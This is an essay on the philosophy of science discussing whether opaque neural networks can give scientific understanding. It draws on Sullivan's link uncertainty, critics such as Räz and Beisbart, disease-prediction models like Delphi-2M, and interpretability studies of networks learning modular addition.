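Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the usual reasons for trusting a scientific tool don't apply to deep learning. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but argues that the justification differs from the one for instruments or human experts, and that a good track record isn't enough.

Some instruments work through a physical process. People could trust a mercury thermometer within tested limits before anyone could explain why mercury expands when it warms. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed from known principles, and scientists trust them because they know the principles and when they apply. According to Duede, a neural network fits neither description, because its output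 depends on a mathematical function rather than on a direct physical link to the thing it describes, and nobody knows what principles, if any, the function embodies.

Scientists can't trust a network the way they trust an expert, either. A physicist can accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has examined the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them as they can a proof.

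Scientists can still judge a network by its track record, normally by testing it on examples that it did not see in training. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, but only for examples drawn in the same way. Duede notes that networks with equally good test results can behave very differently in use, and that rare kinds of input can be too numerous for a test to cover. Doboszewski and Elder mention networks that estimated the density of matter in the universe to within 10% from a single simulated galaxy, but networks trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another.

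The contrast with instruments is less sharp than Duede suggests. A trained network is a fixed function, so apart from rounding it responds to the same input as consistently as mercury responds to heat. The more important difference is how far test results extend to untested cases. A thermometer that is correct at 20 and 30 degrees is very probably close to correct at 25, because mercury expands smoothly and only a few other conditions, such as pressure, matter. A million-pixel picture can vary in so many ways that scientists often can't tell which new pictures are similar enough to the tested ones for the results to apply. A specification would fill this gap, as it does for a factorial routine, but the network has none.

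This is also the main difficulty for computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations and extend their view to other uses of computers only where suitable methods exist for establishing reliability. They consider verification one of the strongest sources of reliability, but it requires a statement of what the program should compute. For an asteroid-finding network, the only such statement is "find the trails" and a collection of examples. Scientists can still compare several networks, but those trained on the same examples may fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

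The objection matters much less when scientists can check each output independently, as they did with the asteroid trails. Duede agrees that opacity is irrelevant in such cases. Doboszewski and Elder, who are sympathetic to reliabilism, likewise want independent agreement before astronomers trust a network in unexplored domains. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether this is a new kind of justification. Neither account gives a scientist who has only a test score enough reason to ignore how the network works when applying it to unfamiliar data.

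## Evidence linking a model to the world

A program that runs Schelling's model can be free of bugs, and agree with every other correct program, without explaining why any actual city is segregated. To explain that, a researcher also needs evidence about the city. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and considers it a greater obstacle than hidden implementation details.

### Possible and actual explanations

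Schelling wanted to know whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. The checkerboard bears on this question only if the coins stand for people of different races, the empty squares for available houses, and the rule for moving for a preference about neighbours. The model then gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce a phenomenon, without evidence that it does.

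A how-actually explanation needs that evidence as well. Two cities could have the same pattern of segregation, one because families moved away from streets where few neighbours were like them, and the other because banks refused mortgages to black families outside certain districts. A run of Schelling's model might match both patterns equally well, but it gives the right cause only for the first city. To know which kind of city she is studying, a researcher needs evidence from outside the program about how people came to live where they do.

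Sullivan thinks Schelling's model could not explain actual segregation when he published it in 1971, because nobody had yet connected personal preferences with real moves. She cites William Clark's 1991 and 1992 studies of residential preferences as tests of that connection, and says they gave limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause. The model had not changed in those twenty years. Sullivan adds that the link between the model and the world also depends on a lack of evidence for a different, overriding cause.

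According to Sullivan, the model is still necessary with this evidence in hand. A survey can show that people have mild preferences about their neighbours, but the model is needed to show that such preferences can produce a sharply divided city.

### Three networks with unequal support

Sullivan extends the argument to machine learning by comparing three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. Her argument that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding depends on this comparison, although the networks date from 2016 to 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest.

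The first is Deep Patient, the disease predictor from Mount Sinai (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016). Its network condenses 41,072 kinds of entry in medical records into 500 numbers per patient. For each of 78 diseases, a separate "random forest", which combines 100 decision trees, then uses those numbers to predict the patient's risk. Miotto and colleagues tested the system on 76,214 patients. Given one patient who developed a disease within a year and one who did not, the system gave the first patient the higher risk about 77% of the time, averaged over the diseases, compared with 66% for random forests that used the raw records and 50% for guessing.

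Sullivan reports that Deep Patient increased accuracy by 15%. This is a relative increase, from 80.5% to 92.9% of predictions correct. Accuracy is also a weak measure for uncommon diseases. If 2% of patients develop a disease, a program that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time.

Deep Patient did poorly on some common conditions, including diabetes without complications, where it scored below 60% on the ranking measure. Miotto and colleagues attribute this partly to their data, which recorded how often a patient had a laboratory test but not the result. Doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is a poor guide to who has it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' testing decisions rather than the diseases themselves. The model therefore shows that it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past medical records, but not why certain entries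 are associated with it.

Sullivan's second example is a network that classifies pictures of skin. In *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) used 129,450 images and compared the network with at least 21 dermatologists on cases confirmed by biopsy. Sullivan writes that the researchers claimed to outperform dermatologists. In the paper's summary, they claim only performance "on par" with the experts, although the network did beat the experts' average. Sullivan considers link uncertainty much lower here than for Deep Patient, because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma and use that knowledge to decide which moles to biopsy. The training images mostly showed white skin, so the model is unreliable for other patients. Sullivan treats this as a limit on which patients the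 understanding applies to.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published the third network in 2018. It inferred sexual orientation from dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five pictures of each person in a pair, it correctly identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth affects both sexual orientation and facial shape.

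Sullivan replies that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and that other research counts against the theory. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a critique of the study, makes a similar point about the study's composite images, in which the average straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, list two later studies that replicated their result with independently collected data. These replications support the claim that photographs contain information about orientation, but they don't support the hormone theory in particular, because a network could detect make-up in new photographs as easily as bone structure.

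The skin network also scored above 91% on the same ranking measure in each of its comparisons with dermatologists. Two networks can therefore predict about equally well even when extensive medical knowledge supports one and the other is supposed to support a theory that the evidence mostly contradicts.

### What a current disease model learned

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, describe Delphi-2M, a more recent counterpart to Deep Patient. They adapted the design of the language model GPT-2 to predict a person's next diagnosis and its timing instead of the next word. They trained the model on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. On participants left out of training, it scored an average of 76% on the ranking measure,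 falling to 70% for diagnoses ten years ahead. These scores compare people of the same sex and similar age, so the model can't raise its score just by predicting more illness for older people. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker did.

Shmatko and colleagues also found that the model had learned how the data were collected. UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals and registries, but some people lack some of these sources. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times higher, on average, for people who had another hospital record. For example, hospitals made 93% of the recorded diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the predicted rate was eight times higher for people with any other hospital data.

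Some of this difference is probably medical, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But if two participants are equally ill and the study lacks hospital records for one of them, any septicaemia that person develops will hardly ever appear in the data. A model can therefore improve its score by learning whose records are missing, which helps it predict what the database will contain but is unrelated to how septicaemia develops.

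Recruitment also distorted the data. Most participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Recorded mortality jumps above zero on the day people join. Shmatko and colleagues warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated information collected on the same day.

Shmatko and colleagues applied the model without retraining to 1.93 million Danes to see how far its patterns held elsewhere. Its average score was 67%, compared with 69% for later data from UK Biobank. Some of the drop may be because the Danish data did not include weight, smoking or drinking. Denmark's registers cover the whole population, so the British gaps in hospital data could not have produced the Danish result. The test therefore reduces link uncertainty, and it did not require reading the network's weights. However, it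 supports the model only as a predictor, and the researchers caution against treating the dependencies the model found as causes that doctors could act on.

### What the comparison leaves out

Sullivan argues that since her three networks are equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must explain the difference. This is a good argument if the networks are equally opaque, but she asserts this without offering a measure of opacity, and the systems are built differently. Deep Patient passes its 500 numbers to a random forest, while the skin classifier is a single network that goes from pixels to diagnosis.

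Even if the three models are equally opaque, comparing them can't show that opacity is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that we could score a model's transparency and the strength of its link to the world from 0 to 1, and that the understanding it gives is the product of the two scores.

| Network | Strength of link | Understanding at transparency 0.5 | Understanding at transparency 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
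| Sexual orientation | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Deep Patient | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Skin cancer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Sullivan's comparison corresponds to the third column, where differences in the link explain all the differences in understanding. Yet making the models fully transparent would double the understanding each one provides. To find out whether opacity matters, we would have to compare models with the same supporting evidence that differ in how much their users know about them.

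Suppose a survey finds that a city's residents require at least 40% of their neighbours to be similar to them. In Boke and colleagues' simulations of Schelling's model, whether some boards segregated at that level depended on the search rule, which sets how agents look for new homes. Two researchers have the survey and the same program, but only one knows the program's search rule. She can check whether residents look for homes that way. The other researcher can't, and so can't tell whether the survey supports the program's explanation.

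Sullivan could answer that the search rule belongs to the high-level algorithm, which she agrees a user must know. She makes a similar allowance for neural networks. One of her examples is a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, can expose such shortcuts. They show only roughly what a network is doing, but Sullivan thinks such tests give enough knowledge "to open the door to understanding."

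This allowance makes it harder to separate link uncertainty from opacity. Dermatologists' knowledge of moles supports the skin classifier only if the classifier responds to the moles. If photographers had placed rulers next to suspicious moles more often than next to others, a network could have scored well by detecting rulers, and knowledge of dermatology would not have justified using it to understand melanoma. Esteva and colleagues showed that their network's last hidden layer placed images of the same disease close together, but this doesn't identify the features the network used to group them. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* notes that the network generated its own diagnostic criteria, and that outsiders could not validate the results because Esteva and colleagues had not released the data.

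The three networks therefore support a narrower claim than Sullivan draws from them. Scientists need evidence about the world to get from a prediction to an actual explanation, but they may need to know something about the model before they can tell which evidence is relevant.

### Links outside the model and inside it

Kaiser and colleagues take the term "link uncertainty" from Sullivan, who uses it for uncertainty about the link between a model and its target phenomenon. They use it for uncertainty about the "empirical validity of internal functions" that turn an oracle's inputs into predictions. To reduce this uncertainty, scientists first identify these functions and then test some or all of them against evidence.

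The two versions are nearly the same for Schelling's model. Its internal function is the rule for moving, which anyone can read, and testing that rule means studying how people move. The versions differ for a trained network. Suppose a disease model gives people with gum disease a higher risk of heart attack, and a clinical trial then finds that treating their gums prevents heart attacks. The trial strengthens the link in Sullivan's sense, and she lists clinical trials, long-term studies and further statistical models as ways to do this. But scientists still have to find out how the network calculates heart attack risk from gum disease, and whether that function is valid, to establish the link in Kaiser and colleagues' sense. The function might, for instance, wrongly keep the risk high for decades after successful treatment.

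Kaiser and colleagues' change of definition means that someone has to open the box, at least to some extent, because nobody can test a function before identifying it. They say that identifying and testing the links may make an oracle less opaque. Under their definition, Sullivan's thesis that link uncertainty rather than opacity blocks understanding would lose most of its point, because the way to reduce link uncertainty is also a way to reduce opacity.

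Sullivan's version requires less. The trial supports using the model to explain heart attacks only if the model's predictions depend on gum disease. A researcher can check this without examining the model's internals, by adding or removing gum disease in a set of records and seeing whether the predicted risk changes. Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP, a more systematic method of this type, which estimates how much each past entry contributes to a prediction by running the model on different parts of the record. For one patient, it attributed a 19-fold rise in the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer to a series of digestive diseases.

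Doboszewski and Elder interpret Sullivan's link uncertainty as a problem of external validity, and report that elsewhere she distinguishes this from internal validity. The 19-fold figure could have either kind of validity without the other. It is internally valid if the model's prediction would have been that much lower without the digestive diseases, and externally valid if people with such diseases do develop pancreatic cancer that much more often.

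Kaiser and colleagues count sensitivity tests like these as one way to identify links, so their requirement is less demanding than the phrase "internal functions" suggests. On both accounts, a scientist who wants to explain something with a network has to know what its predictions depend on, but not the weights and intermediate steps that produce this dependence, unless they affect her answer.

### Accurate data about the wrong question

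Shech and Tamir (2023), Sullivan's critics in the dispute about "mere" implementation, also thought that link uncertainty conflated two problems. *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* distinguishes empirical failures of the link from representational ones. In an empirical failure, scientists lack evidence that the model has any real connection to its target. In a representational failure, the connection may be real, but the data or the model misrepresent what the scientists want to know about.

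In her reply, Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction and illustrates it with a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The network was highly accurate, but medical researchers also wanted help in planning treatment. It classified patients with asthma as low risk, when their risk was low only because of the way hospitals already treated them.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma would die at a rate of 20% under ordinary care, but hospitals treat them so intensively that only 5% do. Then

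P(death | asthma, current care) = 0.05, but P(death | asthma, ordinary care) = 0.20.

A network trained on hospital records learns the first figure, and a test on new patients from the same hospitals confirms it. A doctor deciding who can safely go home needs something closer to the second figure, which the records don't contain. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of the first figure more precise.

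Sullivan suspects that the distinction does not change how opacity relates to understanding. The pneumonia case partly supports this. The misleading figure comes from the hospitals' treatment policy, so someone who knew every weight in the network but nothing about that policy could still believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Opacity can still make such a failure harder to discover. A researcher can compare the network's predictions for two records that differ only in asthma, but only if she thinks to test asthma. Deep Patient has 41,072 kinds of entry she could test, and about 843 million pairs if she suspects that some entries matter only in combination. If a model consisted of a few readable rules, a doctor could see the asthma rule without having thought to look for it. She would still need to know about the hospitals' policy to see what was wrong with the rule.

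Shech and Tamir also propose that machine-learning models help people understand the relationships between features represented in the data. On this view, it is a mistake to expect the models to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan accepts that these relationships are sometimes the right thing to try to understand, but thinks scientists more often use them to understand something else. The network suggests a possible cause, and other research has to establish whether it is an actual one.

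Some philosophers doubt that ordinary neural networks represent anything in the way scientific models do. Users of Schelling's board, for example, can say what the coins and empty squares stand for. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that scientists usually use deep networks without this kind of interpretation, but that they can partly make up for its absence by building constraints from theory into a network's design. If this is right, scientists have to create the representational link themselves, even when a network predicts well.

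### Mechanisms that fit the same data

Jensen raises another objection to the comparison between networks and Schelling's model. Schelling's model began with a known mechanism but no evidence that it operated in any real city, whereas a trained network begins with data about the world but no known mechanism behind the patterns it finds. Jensen therefore thinks Sullivan overstates the role of networks in giving explanations, even possible ones. On this view, the obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the causes that connect the features. Jensen would classify the networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in the data but not the mechanisms responsible for them.

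This describes Delphi-2M better than Sullivan's account does. The model's predictions have plenty of empirical support, including the Danish test, but it remains uncertain why one diagnosis tends to follow another. The disagreement is partly over what "link uncertainty" means, however. Under Sullivan's definition, the evidence must connect the causes or dependencies in a model with those in the world, so uncertainty about causal mechanisms can count as link uncertainty for someone who asks a causal question.

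Examining a network's internal workings may not remove the uncertainty about how it relates to the world. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that when models learn from large sets of indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the observed data almost equally well. In such cases, accurate predictions, even with a coherent explanation, are not enough evidence that scientists have found the real mechanism.

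Delphi-2M predicts an eightfold higher rate of septicaemia for people with earlier hospital records. These people may be more vulnerable to infection, or the study may be more likely to hold their later hospital records. Either would raise the recorded rate. If the training data fit both explanations, a complete description of the network's calculations would show how it uses hospital records, but not how much of the difference is due to illness. To find that out, researchers could compare people whose hospital records are all known to be complete.

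## Whether a trained neural network is an implementation black box

The climate scientist can say which function her factorial routine computes, even though she doesn't know how the routine works. Someone who trains a neural network knows a great deal about how it was made, but much less about what it computes. Sullivan and her critics disagree about whether knowing how the network was made is enough for it to count as an implementation black box.

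### What the maker of a network knows

Sullivan argues that a trained network is not a black box at the highest level, which would mean knowing only its inputs and outputs. The network's maker also knows, for example, how a single node works. The node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed curve, called an activation function, to the total. If it receives 0.5 and 0.2 with weights of 2 and −1, the total is 0.8, which the sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation function, turns into about 0.69. The node then passes that number to the next layer.

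The maker chooses the number of layers, the number of nodes in each, the activation function and the form of the input data. A training algorithm then sets the weights. It usually starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers, and repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. The maker then tests the network on examples left out of training.

Some of the hidden details are like the inside of the factorial routine. A modeller who writes "sig(…)" in her code calls a library routine without knowing how it calculates the curve. Sullivan treats deeper gaps as hidden implementation too. The modeller can't predict which data will matter most or interpret the weights that training produces, and some training methods switch off randomly chosen nodes. Sullivan grants that this leaves the modeller with less control than Schelling had over his checkerboard.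 But the modeller can draw on a large body of knowledge about how to build networks that work on new data, and she can test the finished network indirectly.

Most of this knowledge is about the network's history. Suppose two teams train the same type of network in the same way to tell wolves from dogs, but in one team's photographs all the wolves stand in snow. That team's network may learn to detect snow instead of wolves. Both teams can describe their task, architecture and training method, and both can report a high test score if each tests on photographs from its own collection. They can't tell from this information which network detects wolves.

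### A function that nobody can state

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that the comparison with factorials fails here. Their example is recognizing handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶.

Even if the network implements the ideal classifier, which gives the right answer for every image, we know that function only for the 70,000 labelled images. Most of the 10²³⁶ possible images are meaningless speckle, which Räz and Beisbart allow for, but those that show digits are still far too many to label, and it would probably be very hard to describe which ones they are. By contrast, the factorial function has infinitely many inputs, but one line of text is enough to define it for all of them.

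This objection is a little less damaging for digit recognition than it seems, because a person can judge any single image by looking at it. A user who sees the network classify a clear 7 as a 2 can recognize a malfunction, just as someone who knows about factorials can reject 294 as the value of 6!. But she can't work out the right answers in advance for images that nobody has seen. Users of Deep Patient are worse off, because no doctor can look at a record and see whether the patient will develop schizophrenia next year.

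Alternatively, the network might implement the function it has actually learned. Räz and Beisbart doubt that "implement" is the right word here, since this function is just the network's own pattern of inputs and outputs. The network therefore can't compute this function incorrectly, whereas a factorial routine can have a bug because there is an independent fact about what it should return.

The learned function is also very complicated. Freeborn (2026) describes its shape in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Many networks use an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes the output with a linear formula within each region. For example, two nodes are enough to compute a number's distance from zero. One outputs x when x is positive, and the other outputs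 −x when x is negative. Their sum is |x|, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero.

A small digit-recognition network with a single hidden layer of 100 nodes has 79,510 adjustable numbers and can divide its inputs into up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) regions. Its maker could have a computer print the formula for any one region, but she could never read them all. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency.

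Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with Schelling's model. Schelling chose his rule for moving before he ran the model, and the rule expresses a simple story that researchers can reason with, in which people leave when they are clearly in the minority. A network's rules come from training and involve too many numbers for anybody to tell a similar story about them.

Sullivan requires the user to know the algorithm's general goal, which is a weaker requirement than knowing the function it computes. All digit-recognition networks have the same goal, to identify the digit, but they can compute different functions and so disagree about a smudged 4. With factorials, anyone who knows the goal also knows the function, so the example seems to support more than it does.

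### What saliency maps show

Sullivan relies partly on saliency maps for knowledge of the finished network. A basic saliency map shows ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, the rate at which the network's score f changes as that pixel changes. Räz and Beisbart point out that this describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image. The map for another image may be quite different, even if the two images look much the same.

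The effect of a tiny change also may not predict the effect of a large one. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both pixels are 1. Slightly darkening either pixel leaves the score at 1, so the map marks both as unimportant. But setting both to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

The maps may also be unreliable for the image in hand. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking them by scrambling a network's weights, or the labels it learned from, and drawing the maps again. If a map shows what the network learned, it should change when that learning is gone. Some widely used methods failed this test and still produced convincing maps after the scrambling.

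Räz and Beisbart conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding faults but give no general understanding of a network. We can't predict from a hundred maps that highlight wolves what a wolf detector will do with the next photograph. Sullivan, who calls the maps approximations, might accept this, so their disagreement is over how much a scientist has to know about a network before she can learn from it.

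### Details of the approximation

A trained network only approximates the relationship it is supposed to capture. Shech and Tamir think that how it does so could affect what the network represents, so they don't regard it as mere implementation, as the ink colour of a map is. They use the term "functionally approximate irrelevance" for cases where how the network approximates the relationship makes no difference for some purpose.

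A small calculation shows why the purpose matters. Let f(x) be the true temperature for some condition x, and let a network compute

g(x) = f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The network's predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01 degrees. But the slope of the added ripple is 10 cos(1000x), so the network's slope can be wrong by as much as 10 degrees per unit of x. A scientist can ignore the ripple if she wants the temperature to a tenth of a degree, but she can't rely on the network if she wants to know how quickly temperature responds to x. Basic saliency maps plot slopes, so two networks with almost identical predictions can have very different maps.

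Sullivan, who denies that these are different kinds of irrelevance, gives the example of a program that draws a subway map. Working out which stations are connected is one of the program's sub-steps, so, like the choice of colour, it is implementation relative to the whole task. Passengers need the finished map to show the right connections, but they don't need it to use a particular colour.

The ripple supports her view, because a detail that is harmless for one question can ruin the answer to another. Still, Tamir and Shech's distinction is useful in practice, because a scientist starting on a new problem can safely guess that ink colour won't matter but has to check whether the approximation does.

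Sullivan agrees with Tamir and Shech that if several methods of interpreting a network pick out the same features as most important, a scientist needs to know less about how the network arrives at its estimates. She admits that her original paper did not say which learned weights a scientist must know about, or at what level of description. This comes close to conceding that calling a neural network's details "implementation" doesn't settle whether a scientist can leave them unknown, just as it didn't for Schelling's relocation rule.

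### Success that nobody can explain

Räz and Beisbart's main argument concerns why networks succeed on new examples. They rely on a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which Freeborn also describes. The experimenters trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled at random, so the networks could fit the labels only by memorizing them. The networks fitted them perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same kind of network did well on images it had never seen.

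Sullivan's list of what a maker knows includes the architecture and the training method. But these were the same in both cases, so knowing them doesn't explain why a network generalizes in one and memorizes in the other. Test results show whether a network has generalized or memorized, but not why. Räz and Beisbart report that theorists have made progress since 2017, though mostly on simplified models.

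If scientists don't know why a network succeeds, they can't rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia network did with asthma patients. Räz and Beisbart think that proving mathematical limits on a network's errors would help, since a network that provably does well even in the worst case is unlikely to depend on accidental correlations. This seems too hopeful, because such proofs need assumptions about the data, usually that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The low death rate among asthma patients held for new patients at the same hospitals, so a network that relied on it could still stay within the proven limits.

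Sullivan could respond that reliance on accidental correlations is a problem with the link between the model and the world. Räz and Beisbart answer that it is also a gap in our knowledge of the model, because which features a network uses and how it combines them are facts about the network. They conclude that the two problems can't be cleanly separated, a difficulty that also came up with the skin classifier.

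Scientists also don't fully understand how a network develops during training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call it "prediction opacity" when we don't know which real-world patterns a finished network encodes, and "learning opacity" when we don't understand how its weights develop. Designers can record every weight at every step and still not understand the process. In grokking, for instance, a network suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

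Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, much as a slight nudge to a ball on the ridge of a roof decides which side it rolls down. Each adjustment changes the network that the next adjustment acts on. The course of training depends on the particular data. Networks learn through these properties, so removing them would change how networks learn, and Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is permanent.

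A scientist who uses a finished network may not need to know any of this, just as the climate scientist needn't know how many drafts her factorial routine went through. It matters if another training run would have given her a different answer, which she can check by making more runs. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* describes a 2021 weather project that used different random seeds to produce 32 networks. If all 32 predict tomorrow's temperature to within one degree of each other, and she can tolerate an error of one degree, she can ignore which seed produced the network she uses. The networks may still share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

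### What an explanation would take

Suppose one of these networks correctly predicts a thunderstorm. In this 2025 paper, Beisbart asks whether the scientist who ran the network now understands why the storm occurred. The scientist knows how to train the network and read its inputs and outputs, but little else about it. Beisbart calls this the "simple setting" and sets out five conditions for understanding. These conditions follow the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief and are broad enough to fit many theories of explanation.

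| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Explanation | An argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, cause or mechanism, and leaves out what is irrelevant |
| Correctness | The explanation is true, or at least fits the data in central respects |
| Acceptance | The scientist believes the explanation or accepts it in some weaker way |
| Ability | She can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in other conditions |
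| Justification | She has good reasons for accepting it |

The network supplies an argument of sorts: yesterday's measurements had certain values, and today's weather depends on yesterday's in the way the network's function specifies, so there is a storm today. But the argument doesn't mention a law or a cause. The second premise may contain one, if somebody could break it down into statements about air and heat, but the scientist doesn't know whether it does. She therefore has no explanation to accept or reason with, even if the network contains one. Beisbart compares her to someone who trusts that a friend knows where the party is without knowing the place herself.

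The programmers of an ordinary weather simulation, by contrast, know that it contains the relevant laws, because they put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They know this even when nobody can follow the simulation's calculations. Beisbart infers that the trouble with networks is that we lack a description of what they do in terms of the weather, not that they are opaque in Humphreys's sense. But by Humphreys's definition, a network would also be opaque to a scientist who lacked a description she needed.

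Researchers have sometimes found a law inside a network. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

Scientists can learn more if they run a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger studied a random forest trained on monthly changes in the Earth's temperature and on the factors that heat or cool the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influence. This suggests that human influence is at least part of the cause, and scientists can draw that conclusion without looking inside the model. They do have to know that the model gets the relationship between its inputs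 and temperature right, and that no cause missing from the model changes along with human influence. Even then, they identify one cause without learning how it warms the planet.

Beisbart uses this to reconcile the two sides. Getting a correct answer from one run of a network typically does not explain anything, but skilled use of a network over many runs can contribute to an explanation. Sullivan's position is compatible with much of this, since she too relies on other research to confirm the possible causes that a network suggests.

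Räz and Beisbart object that some of her examples don't suggest a possible cause. Deep Patient can predict schizophrenia, for instance, but this doesn't show what could cause it. They accept her thesis for a weaker kind of understanding, in which someone grasps how parts of a subject are connected without being able to explain why.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. But these explain the network's behaviour, while Beisbart wants an explanation of the weather. For example, "it responds to snow" is a good explanation of what a bad wolf detector does, but it explains nothing about wolves.

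Freeborn also suggests that extraction may be hard because networks often capture real regularities, but in fragments that each work in a limited range, and in terms that don't match the subject's natural variables. A weather network organized like that would have no single part that a meteorologist could recognize as a law.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have had more success with small networks trained on arithmetic, where they know the correct function in advance. A favourite task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock, because 9 + 7 = 16 and 16 − 12 = 4.

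*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for this task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour circle, each hour spans 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the numbers | Add the angles: 270° + 210° = 480° | Find the point halfway between the two positions, which lies in the direction 240° |
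| Read off the answer | 480° − 360° = 120°, the position of 4 | The line through the centre at 240° and 60° stands for 4 |

The clock method needs multiplication because the network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It computes the new position using the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. For 9 and 7, these give −0.5 and 0.866, the coordinates of 120°.

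The pizza method first averages the coordinates, which is easier for a network. The halfway point for 9 and 7 is (−0.433, −0.75). For 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, the halfway point is at 60°, directly across the centre from the first. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

Averaging has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the 12-hour circle, so their halfway point is the centre, which has no direction. Zhong and colleagues used a circle of 59 numbers, where no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer c, for inputs a and b, are roughly

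clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. For two numbers 29 apart, the extra factor in the pizza score is only about 0.027 when k = 1, so the signal nearly disappears. When k = 2 it is about 0.999. A network can therefore protect itself by using several circles at once.

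Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned from the same training data. Some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. A developer who knew only the task, the training method and the network's perfect test score could not have said which algorithm it had learned.

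Other researchers have since questioned whether these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. In the networks, each circle also narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several circles together leave only one. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares whole groups of nodes across hundreds of networks and finds that networks with the designs associated with the clock and the pizza learn equivalent structures.

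Both descriptions can be right, because Zhong and colleagues compare how networks combine two positions, while McCracken and colleagues compare networks' overall strategy for combining several circles. We would expect this from Blass and colleagues' argument about Euclid's method, in which the number of algorithms depends on which differences we choose to count.

The same network can also have several explanations. For example, a network that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both methods give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

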